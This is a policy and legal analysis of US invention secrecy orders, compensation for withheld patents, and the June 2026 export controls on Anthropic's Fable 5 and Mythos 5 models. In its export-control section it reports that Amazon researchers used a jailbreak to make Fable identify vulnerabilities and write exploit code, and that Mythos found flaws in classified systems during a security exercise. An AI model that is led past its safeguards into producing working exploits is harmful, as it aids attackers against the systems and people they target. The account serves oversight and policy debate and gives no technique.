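The Patent Office counts secrecy orders by fiscal year, which ends in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the office's figures up to 2024. The 2025 figures come from two secondary sources. *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video, gives the total and the number of orders on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page updated after its stated date, gives the numbers of new and rescinded orders. These 2025 figures are consistent with the official total for 2024.

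| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The total has risen from 5,579 in 2015, mainly because agencies impose orders faster than they lift them. The number of new orders nearly tripled in 2024, with the Navy requesting 168 and the Air Force 113. None of the new orders were imposed on private inventors. The published table does not explain the increase. The examiners' union told the court that about 50 of 600,000 applications a year are placed under an order, which is well below the official figures for 2023 and 2024.

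"John Doe" orders apply to people and companies that are neither part of the government nor working for it under contract. These orders have become less common. Agencies obtained 194 in the five years to 2019 and 76 in the next five. The growth in patent secrecy therefore comes from defence work, and a private applicant is very unlikely to receive an order. If the union's figure for applications is right, the 18 orders in 2025 amounted to about one for every 33,000 applications.

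The NSA, the agency most likely to care about a code-breaking patent, requested only two orders in 2024 and none in the four years before that. This could mean that it sees little worth suppressing, or that people who make important code-breaking discoveries seldom try to patent them.

Few inventions seem to have much commercial success after a secrecy order ends. Agencies lifted 77 orders in 2018. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the Patent Office said it had no record of any. Some owners may have abandoned their applications for unrelated reasons, and economic research on wartime orders offers better evidence of the economic harm.

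### What is known about AI

No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because official figures are broken down by agency and type rather than by technology, and an applicant under an order is forbidden to describe the invention.

The available screening lists also don't show how agencies treat AI today. A 1971 list, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained through a freedom of information request, includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. It also has a very broad entry for weapons systems whose components produce "a unique result or results". The list shows that agencies have long wanted to review civilian technologies with military uses. The government blacked out almost all of a 2009 version before releasing it, according to Nestor. It is safer to guess that agencies screen for cryptography,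 since the government placed secrecy orders on cryptographers' work in 1978.

Nestor argues that keeping the current list secret is unfair to private inventors, who cannot tell which subjects might lead to an order. The standard application form mentions secrecy orders, but the rule it cites gives almost no detail about what might count as a threat. A large AI company can hire patent lawyers who know the system, but a student who finds a new attack on a cipher and files without a lawyer may not learn of the Act until the order arrives.

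### Inventions that never reach the Patent Office

The Act's main weakness is that it does not cover trade secrets. It does not stop a company from using an unpatented training method, teaching it to new staff or later publishing it. The possibility of an order also gives a company with a sensitive discovery another reason not to file, so the Act may discourage the disclosures it depends on.

Frontier companies seem to file selectively, based on what is known of their patents. Google has a large portfolio of AI patents, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much younger, have far fewer. Several patents that OpenAI received in 2024 cover ways to insert text into a document, generate computer code and connect a model to outside services. A competitor could copy the general idea of such features after using the product, and OpenAI would have some chance of noticing. Neither reason to file applies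 to training methods used internally, because competitors can't observe them by using the product and the company would be unlikely to notice if a competitor copied them.

The public record is incomplete, however. The patent office normally publishes applications eighteen months after they are first filed, and applicants who do not seek foreign patents can ask it not to publish theirs until it grants the patent. Some recent applications on training methods may therefore be unpublished, though the government's screeners would have seen them.

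An American inventor can also publish first and apply for a patent within a year. By the time the screeners see the application, foreign governments may have read the paper. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for earlier disclosures, especially those made abroad. She proposes narrowing the exceptions for inventions that fall under the Act and giving inventors better notice of which subjects are at risk. The notice would help honest applicants, but narrower exceptions would make patents less attractive to AI researchers, who often publish quickly. Some would publish without filing.

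A secrecy order also may not stop someone who makes the same discovery independently from publishing it. Suppose a second company finds the same attack on the cipher in May 2027, two months after the first received its order. The order binds the first company, its successors and others with a legal tie to it, and the criminal penalty requires knowledge of the order. If the second company doesn't know about the order and didn't get the technique from the first, it may publish. The first company would then have lost the credit for the discovery, but it could ask the government to lift the order because secrecy no longer serves a purpose.

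The second company could publish its discovery, but it would lose this freedom if it applied for a patent itself. The Patent Office's rules extend an existing order to any other application that discloses a significant part of the same invention. Simultaneous discovery has long occurred in science, but it should become more common when several companies use similarly capable models to work on the same ciphers.

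### Secret patents in other countries

Britain has a system similar to the American one under its Patents Act 1977. The Patent Office can stop publication if an application contains information that might harm national security or public safety, and it cannot grant the patent while the restriction lasts. The government must reconsider the restriction within nine months of filing and at least once a year afterwards. British residents need permission to file abroad first only if the invention concerns military technology or might endanger security or the public, whereas the American licence requirement covers every invention made in the country. The British waiting period is also shorter, at six weeks.

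China requires a secrecy review before anyone seeks a foreign patent on an invention made there, whatever the inventor's nationality. An inventor who skips the review loses the right to a Chinese patent. China can also grant a patent and keep it secret, and a separate office handles those for national defence. The inventor then gets a patent, which the American system withholds, though a patent that competitors are not allowed to read must be hard to enforce. The British and Chinese rules share the American weakness, because they too depend on someone deciding to file.

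A 1960 NATO agreement lets allies exchange secret applications. If one government has imposed secrecy on a defence invention and allows the owner to file in another member country, the second government must keep the application secret too. According to the USPTO, the United States has reciprocal arrangements with 18 countries, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, which are outside NATO. It has none with the European Patent Office, so a company under an American order that wants protection across Europe must go through the agency that requested the order and file separately in each partner country.

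## Getting paid and keeping ownership when an invention is held secret

Under Section 183 of the Invention Secrecy Act, an inventor whose patent is withheld because of a secrecy order has the right to ask the US government for "just compensation". Few private inventors are known to have received any.

### Who can claim

Under the U.S. Code, the patent applicant, or anyone who has taken over the applicant's rights, can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the secrecy order. The claim can cover damage that the order caused, the government's use of the invention after the applicant disclosed it, or both. Full-time federal employees cannot claim for inventions they made while working for the government.

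An applicant can apply for compensation only after the Patent Office gives notice that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order. The right to apply ends six years after the patent issues. If the invention turns out to be unpatentable, which could happen with a code-breaking technique, the applicant never receives the notice and so has no claim under this section, however long the order lasted.

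The agency can settle the claim in full. If the two sides cannot agree, the U.S. Code lets the agency pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the claimant can sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington or in their local federal district court. An owner who never applied to the agency can still sue after the patent issues, but only in the Court of Federal Claims.

Section 183 compensation for government use ends when the patent issues, according to Finnegan's account of *Hornback*, a 2010 appeal ruling. For later use, the owner has to sue under the general law on government use of patents, which lets the owner recover money but not stop the use.

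### What inventors have received

The largest award in the cases described here went to Farrand Optical, a wartime maker of bombsights. In 1943 the Air Force wanted a gunsight for the B-29 bomber that could scan a whole hemisphere, and Farrand's chief engineer, Robert Tripp, designed one. Farrand itself asked for the secrecy order, which lasted from 1949 to 1954, because its contracts already forbade disclosure. The government bought 1,646 sights containing the invention from Eastman Kodak for more than $40 million, and Farrand sued for a share.

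In *Farrand Optical Co. v. United States* (1961), Judge Ryan first decided what share of each sight's cost to attribute to Tripp's invention. The government proposed about 30%, and Farrand more than 70%. Ryan reduced Farrand's figures by 40%, which left between 42% and 48%, depending on the model. He set a royalty that fell from 5% on the first $1 million to 2% on anything above $10 million. The royalties came to $551,154, and an allowance for late payment raised the award to $657,622.

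Farrand lost part of the award on appeal. Judge Waterman's 1962 opinion in *Farrand* held that the case belonged in a different court, but the full appeal court then split four to four, which let Ryan's jurisdiction stand. Later in 1963, Judge Moore's opinion approved the royalty rates but removed the spare parts, the allowance for late payment and three components that Farrand had developed at government expense. Without the spare parts and the allowance, Ryan's scale gives about $502,000, and removing the components would have reduced that further. Farrand therefore received at most slightly more than 1% of what the government had paid Kodak.

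Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic received much less. According to their 2014 *Complaint and Jury Demand*, the Air Force had obtained two secrecy orders on their invention, in 2009 and 2013. In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force*, a federal court in Michigan dismissed part of their suit in 2015 and let the rest continue. The government then settled for $63,000, which Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes as a rare payment to private inventors. The Indiana Lawyer's printing of the article reports that Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, regards such moves as deliberate attempts to avoid a precedent on the constitutional question. If he is right, the sum is weak evidence of what the invention was worth.

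Nobody can say how much the government has paid in total. A committee of the U.S. Congress found in 1980 that neither the Patent Office nor the armed services' patent board kept track, and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

### Proving a loss

Unlike most claimants, Farrand had invoices as evidence, because the government had bought the invention in quantity. An inventor who claims for lost business has to prove instead what customers would have done if they had been allowed to see the invention.

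The first draft of the Invention Secrecy Act compensated inventors only for government use of their inventions, as Judge Young recounts in *Weiss v. United States* (2001). The Defense Department asked Congress to add compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order itself, although it had never received such a claim under the wartime law and thought the amounts would be hard to calculate. Congress agreed, but legislators at the hearings showed little patience with speculative claims, and courts have since required proof of "actual damages".

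James Constant, a radar engineer, could not prove that a secrecy order had caused his losses. The order kept his invention, a radar label for identifying vehicles and containers, secret for 15 months in 1970 and 1971. He asked for $165,523 in lost profits, $62,184 in business losses and about $4,700 for the cost of fighting the order, plus compensation for delayed foreign patents and the lost chance to compete. In *Constant v. United States* (1982), Judge Seto awarded him nothing. Constant was the only witness. Two banks had refused him loans without mentioning the order, and the railroads had already committed themselves to a rival system. A railroad association did return his proposal because of the order, but Seto found no independent evidence that it would have paid for the work. Seto denied the legal costs because the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover them.

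Richard Weiss, who invented a way to measure the forces on an aircraft wing with optical fibres, lost because he had no evidence of any customers. Young wrote that Weiss had shown a "bright idea" but not a "valuable idea". Weiss also had not filed abroad, though his secrecy order allowed it, because he mistakenly thought that using the permit would waive his claim against the United States. The waiver protected only the foreign governments.

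James Linick had a better case, since he had sold earlier patents on guided munitions to Bofors, a Swedish arms company, for $2 million. He claimed $2.5 million for three later applications under secrecy orders. In *Linick v. USA* (2012), Judge Wheeler rejected the claim because Linick had offered the technology to the Army and several contractors before the first order, and none had shown serious interest. Wheeler wrote that Linick "cannot have it both ways" by arguing that secrecy kept him from forming business relationships and that, without them, he had no reason to request a permit to disclose more.

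Wheeler's reply is hard on an inventor who must reveal an idea to interest anyone in it. But a court has no other obvious way to distinguish an invention that would have succeeded without the secrecy order from one that would have failed anyway. A company with a sensitive method can improve its position by getting written offers before it files, requesting a permit that names the customer, and keeping the refusal if the permit is denied.

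### When the evidence is secret

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it could harm national security. Sometimes this ends the case. In 2015, a court dismissed a former CIA officer's discrimination suit on the government's argument that nobody could litigate it safely (Aftergood, *Another State Secrets Case Ends in Dismissal*, 2015).

The state secrets privilege is a particular problem in inventors' suits because every invention under a secrecy order is secret. Otto Halpern sued while his order was still in force. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the appeal court allowed a closed trial if the trial judge could hold one without a serious risk of leaks. It reasoned that Congress would otherwise have created a right that existed only when officials permitted it. But *Halpern* binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont,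 and most frontier AI companies are in California.

The same appeal court was more cautious in *Clift v. United States* (1979), which concerned a coding device. It let the government withhold the documents the inventor wanted, which left him with little evidence. But it did not let the government end the suit, because he had not conceded that he would lose without them.

The privilege is more likely to obstruct a claim for government use than a claim for lost business. A claimant can use its own letters from customers to show lost business, but only the government knows whether an intelligence agency has used a code-breaking method. Linick's case, which was mainly about his sales efforts, went through a three-day trial, and the parties asked for only two small redactions in the published opinion.

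If the state secrets privilege makes a fair decision impossible, the court may leave both sides where they were, which means an unpaid inventor stays unpaid. The Supreme Court did roughly that in a dispute over the Navy's cancelled A-12 bomber. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Supremely Unsatisfying*, the ruling spared two contractors a $1.35 billion repayment because secrecy had prevented them from defending themselves, but apparently did not let them collect more money from the Navy.

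### A hypothetical claim

Suppose a small company invents a way to run a large AI model on a drone's onboard chip. The government imposes a secrecy order in March 2027. In March 2029 the Patent Office tells the company that the invention is patentable, and the company can claim compensation from then on. The government lifts the order in 2032.

Before the order, an American manufacturer had offered in writing to pay $2 million a year for a two-year licence, with an option for three more years. The company asked for a permit to show the manufacturer the method, and the agency refused. The manufacturer then withdrew its offer by letter and gave the order as its reason. Supporting the licence would have cost the company $400,000 a year. Meanwhile, the government bought $80 million of equipment that used the method, and the method accounted for a quarter of that cost.

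| Item | Company's claim | What a court would probably accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, first two years | $4 million | $3.2 million | The offer and the letter show a real loss, but the company saved the cost of support. |
| Licence, three optional years | $6 million | Nothing | The manufacturer had not committed itself. |
| Forecast sales to others | $30 million | Nothing | The company can name no customer. |
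| Royalty for government use | $4 million (5% of $80 million) | $540,000 | Ryan's scale applies only to the invention's $20 million share. |
| Cost of fighting the order | $300,000 | Nothing | Seto held that the Act does not cover it. |
| Total | $44.3 million | $3.74 million | |

The licence figure is optimistic, since Constant, Weiss and Linick all recovered nothing for lost business. Without the manufacturer's letter, the company might receive only the royalty. If the government withheld its purchase records as state secrets, the company might lose the royalty too. The royalty scale is also more than sixty years old, and a court could choose another. For example, a flat 5% on the invention's share would give $1 million.

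If the agency agreed that the claim was worth $3.74 million but the two sides still failed to settle, the agency could pay up to $2.805 million at once, and the company could sue for the other $935,000. If the agency valued the claim at $1 million, it could pay no more than $750,000 before the suit.

### Trade secrets shown to the government

Section 183 does not cover trade secrets, so a company that shows an agency its weights or training methods has to rely on other laws to keep them confidential.

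The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. The company cannot sue under that Act, but under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it can ask a court to block an agency's planned release.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company should therefore get that promise in writing before it shares the information.

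The promise also affects whether the company can demand payment if the government breaks it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, and the agency proposed to use the data in judging competitors' products and to publish some of it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property that the government cannot take without compensation. But Monsanto could claim only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978 companies knew from the law how the agency might use their data, so Monsanto accepted that risk when it submitted its own.

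An AI company that gives an agency a model under a confidentiality agreement would have a fairly strong claim if officials passed the weights to a competitor. Its claim would be much weaker if the government ordered it to keep a method secret, because the company would still own the method and could often use it internally. Young dismissed Weiss's argument that his secrecy orders were a taking, citing an earlier ruling that a secrecy order is not in itself a taking and that inventors must use section 183. An owner of an unpatented method cannot use that section, and courts have not settled whether a long ban on selling or sharing such a method would be a taking. A company that merely agrees to an official's request has probably given up any claim, unless it negotiated a price.

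### What the government gains by contract

A defence contractor normally keeps ownership of the technology it develops, but the government receives a licence to use it. Under the Defense Department's standard terms, the licence depends mainly on who paid for the development.

| Who paid | What the government may do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use the data or software for any purpose and give it to anyone |
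| Both | Use it internally and share it for government purposes, including with competing contractors; after five years, unless the parties agree otherwise, use it for any purpose |
| The company alone | Use it internally, with narrow exceptions for sharing; for software, usually on a limited number of computers |
| The company alone, for a product it sells commercially | Usually what the company's ordinary commercial licence allows |

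A frontier company will usually prefer the last arrangement, and selling access to a model without delivering the weights protects the company further. Rights in a fine-tuned model are harder to determine. If the company paid to train the original model and the government paid to adapt it, the company would argue that the government gained broad rights only in the adaptation. But the adapted weights are a single set of numbers, and it may be impossible to separate the part that the government paid for. The standard definitions of software and technical data were written for programs and engineering documents, and weights do not fit either definition well. The contract should specify who owns the adapted weights and who may receive a copy.

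Contractors can lose rights through poor paperwork. Before the contract begins, they must list the restrictions they claim, and they must mark what they deliver. The Defense Department presumes it has unlimited rights in unmarked technical data, although a contractor can ask to correct an omission.

The date an invention first worked can matter as much as labels. Farrand's contract of March 1945 gave the government a free, permanent licence to anything first made to work under the contract. Farrand avoided that licence because it had already built a crude version of the gunsight in a brown box, which officials could set on a window sill and look through. Moore accepted the box as proof that the invention already worked, though he thought it was a close question. An AI company could use dated training records and saved copies of its model from before a contract to show that its invention already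 worked.

### Valuing a lead that lasts months

AI methods can become outdated much faster than gunsights, and no court is known to have valued an AI method under a secrecy order. Trade secrets are hard to value even without government secrecy. *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, a study of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, found little research or agreement on how to value them.

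A court could start with what the method cost to develop, what similar licences sell for, or what profit the company would have made before competitors caught up. Development cost is a poor guide, because an expensive method may be worthless once a better one appears. Similar licences would be more useful, but frontier companies rarely license their training methods to one another. The lost profit depends heavily on how long competitors would have taken to catch up. A method that would earn $10 million a month is worth $60 million if competitors need six months to match it, and $180 million if they need eighteen.

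The government could argue that secrecy extended the company's lead, because the company could keep using the method while competitors had no paper or patent to learn from. The company might reply that it couldn't teach the method to new engineers or sell it to customers. Both arguments could be right, and some of the records needed to test them would belong to competitors.

A model that the government withdrew from the market would be easier to value than one it never allowed the company to release, because the company could show its revenue from before the withdrawal. Constant had no such figures. Section 183 would cover either model only if the government had also withheld a patent. Otherwise, the company would need another legal basis for its claim.

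The process is also very slow compared with the pace of AI. Linick filed his first application in February 2002 and learned in December 2007 that it was patentable. He claimed compensation in March 2008, the Army took almost three years to give a substantive answer, and he lost in court in April 2012. Constant complained in his 1970 petition that "the early exploitation of technical advantage is what counts". A company that expects its advantage to last six months would do better to negotiate a licence fee with the agency while the method is still valuable.

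## Ordering a company to withhold a finished model

Classification and patent secrecy are poorly suited to controlling a finished AI model, because the company owns it, has probably not tried to patent it and may already be selling it. Export controls avoid these problems. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two most capable models, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict them.

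### Export controls inside the United States

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, showing source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a company's training code required a licence for India, the company would need one before showing the code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, but not before showing it to an Indian engineer with a green card. The rule therefore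 makes export control resemble secrecy, because it restricts who may learn something.

The bureau normally publishes its rules, but it can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public notice or comment, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Wilful violations of the export rules carry up to 20 years in prison.

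A company has limited recourse in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win than a claim that the agency's evidence was weak.

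A company that challenges an export letter may never see the record behind the government's decision. The government did have to produce such a record in another of its disputes with Anthropic. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the judge called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

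### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21pm on Friday. Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies, so its main terms are not in doubt. Anthropic would need a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

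Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. It had controlled other emerging technologies, including some chip-design software in 2022, but through published rules. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick's restriction was much broader, since it also covered ordinary customers in Canada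 and Britain.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped the consultation that the emerging-technology law requires, and whether other companies' models had the same capabilities.

### The evidence behind the order

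Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. Some of the explanations that emerged elsewhere are better documented than others.

The best documented of these is the jailbreak, or bypass method, that Anthropic had suspected from the start. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

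The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the company's own tests, every model could also reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic named the models it tested, but the government published no comparable results. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the standard to everyone.

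Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, as the body responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This weakens the government's case for so broad an order, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

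Some reports linked the models to tests on the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised security exercise. An Associated Press account in The Standard, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, quotes another unnamed official as saying that Mythos had found some flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them that quickly.

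None of these accounts gives the tests as the reason for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) comes closest, citing an unnamed administration official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) says a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. That suspicion would fit the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does, but the report is unconfirmed and rests on one anonymous source.

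Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had first asked the company to pause the release, without success. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). These accounts could both be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's findings.

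### Who lost access

Rozenshtein pointed out that cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On June 26 Lutnick let the company's foreign staff use Mythos again, but they had to wait until June 30 for Fable, the model in which Amazon had found the flaw.

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded what export control and emergency powers laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

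Allied governments were affected too. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the US government's aim because it cut off allies when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence (reprinted in the Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

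Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, though one thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the agency's security testers had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. Lutnick's letter did not bar American analysts from using the model. If these reports are right, the analysts lost access because Anthropic could comply in time only by shutting off the model for everyone.

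### How access returned

Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on June 26 by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

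In the final letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "to address the risks", as Frenkel and Swanson reported in The New York Times. The government did not say which steps had persuaded it. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answered those instead.

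Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. Officials would see its reports on hackers and other threats before publication, though Anthropic did not promise them a veto. No published licence or contract made these public commitments binding. But Anthropic had good reason to keep them because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry about the government switching off its models again.

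Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to use if they did not follow the voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. On June 26, OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Legion dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful. The main legal question is whether a foreigner who prompts a model and receives an answer has received an export.

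The government would have a good case that Anthropic was exporting technology if it handed over the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never see the weights. Under *§ 734.15*, as published by CustomsMobile, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The bureau had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

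The government could argue instead that the model's answers are exports. If a foreign user gets Mythos to explain how to build a hacking tool that the regulations cover, the explanation might itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without specifying any dangerous outputs.

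The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory could use a model's answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. The essay compares this with reverse engineering, which reconstructs a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. The deemed export rule does not cover that version, even though it can be reverse engineered. The comparison is useful but probably not decisive, because Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities through mass querying.

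Anthropic would probably have had the better case on remote use. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and a full court ruling might have taken months. Negotiating was more practical because a new model can soon lose its lead.

### Other emergency powers

The president has other broad powers over private companies, but they are less suited to keeping a model off the market.

| Power | What it can compel | Main obstacle to withholding a model | Use or threat against AI companies |
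|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Stopping exports and releases to foreign persons without a licence | Remote use may not be an export | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Accepting defence orders and filling them before others | Designed to obtain supplies, not suppress them | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | Giving the government information about a company's work | Does not stop the company from releasing anything | Used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers |
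| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stopping transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Exempts "informational materials" and requires a declared emergency over a foreign threat | No known order withholding an American developer's model |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would be more useful to an agency that wanted to obtain a model than to one that wanted a company to withhold it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove safeguards from its models. The government was then pressing Anthropic to supply more than it wanted to, but four months later it wanted the company to supply less. The Act lets the president allocate goods and services, but the president can control their distribution in the general civilian market only if they are scarce and essential to defence.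 A model that a company can serve to millions of people is not obviously scarce.

President Trump also declined in June to rule out using the Act against Anthropic, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that cites Reuters. The page is weak evidence of a second threat because it wrongly suggests that the models were back online by June 19.

Emergency economic powers could be more effective against foreign customers. The Treasury already uses them to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, without having to show that a service is an export. But the exemption for informational materials is a serious obstacle. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on it to block Trump's attempt to remove TikTok from American app stores. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

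Congress could create a more direct power. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill might not have covered Fable, since no such incident had occurred.

### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter did restrict this kind of remote use.

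The Chinese draft is therefore closer to a trade-secrecy measure. A Chinese company could sell a restricted model's answers to a customer in Brazil, but might need permission to install the model in a Brazilian data centre, where someone could copy its weights. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A government can do little to recover what anyone can download, but the exemption might encourage companies to publish early, before officials can object.

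The draft sets out categories that every company can read, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction from a private letter. While they wait for the final list, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### How much an export order keeps secret

The June order stopped people from using two models, but it did not classify any information about them. Anthropic's American engineers could keep working on the models without security clearances. The company announced the order the same evening, and later described the jailbreak and named other models that could do the same thing. A patent secrecy order would have barred the company from disclosing the invention to anyone new.

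The order also could not withdraw the answers Fable had given users during its three days on sale. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that reproduced Amazon's findings, so foreign hackers did not need Fable for that task. The order did more to protect any capabilities unique to Mythos, because few people had access to it and Anthropic held the weights. The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published them.

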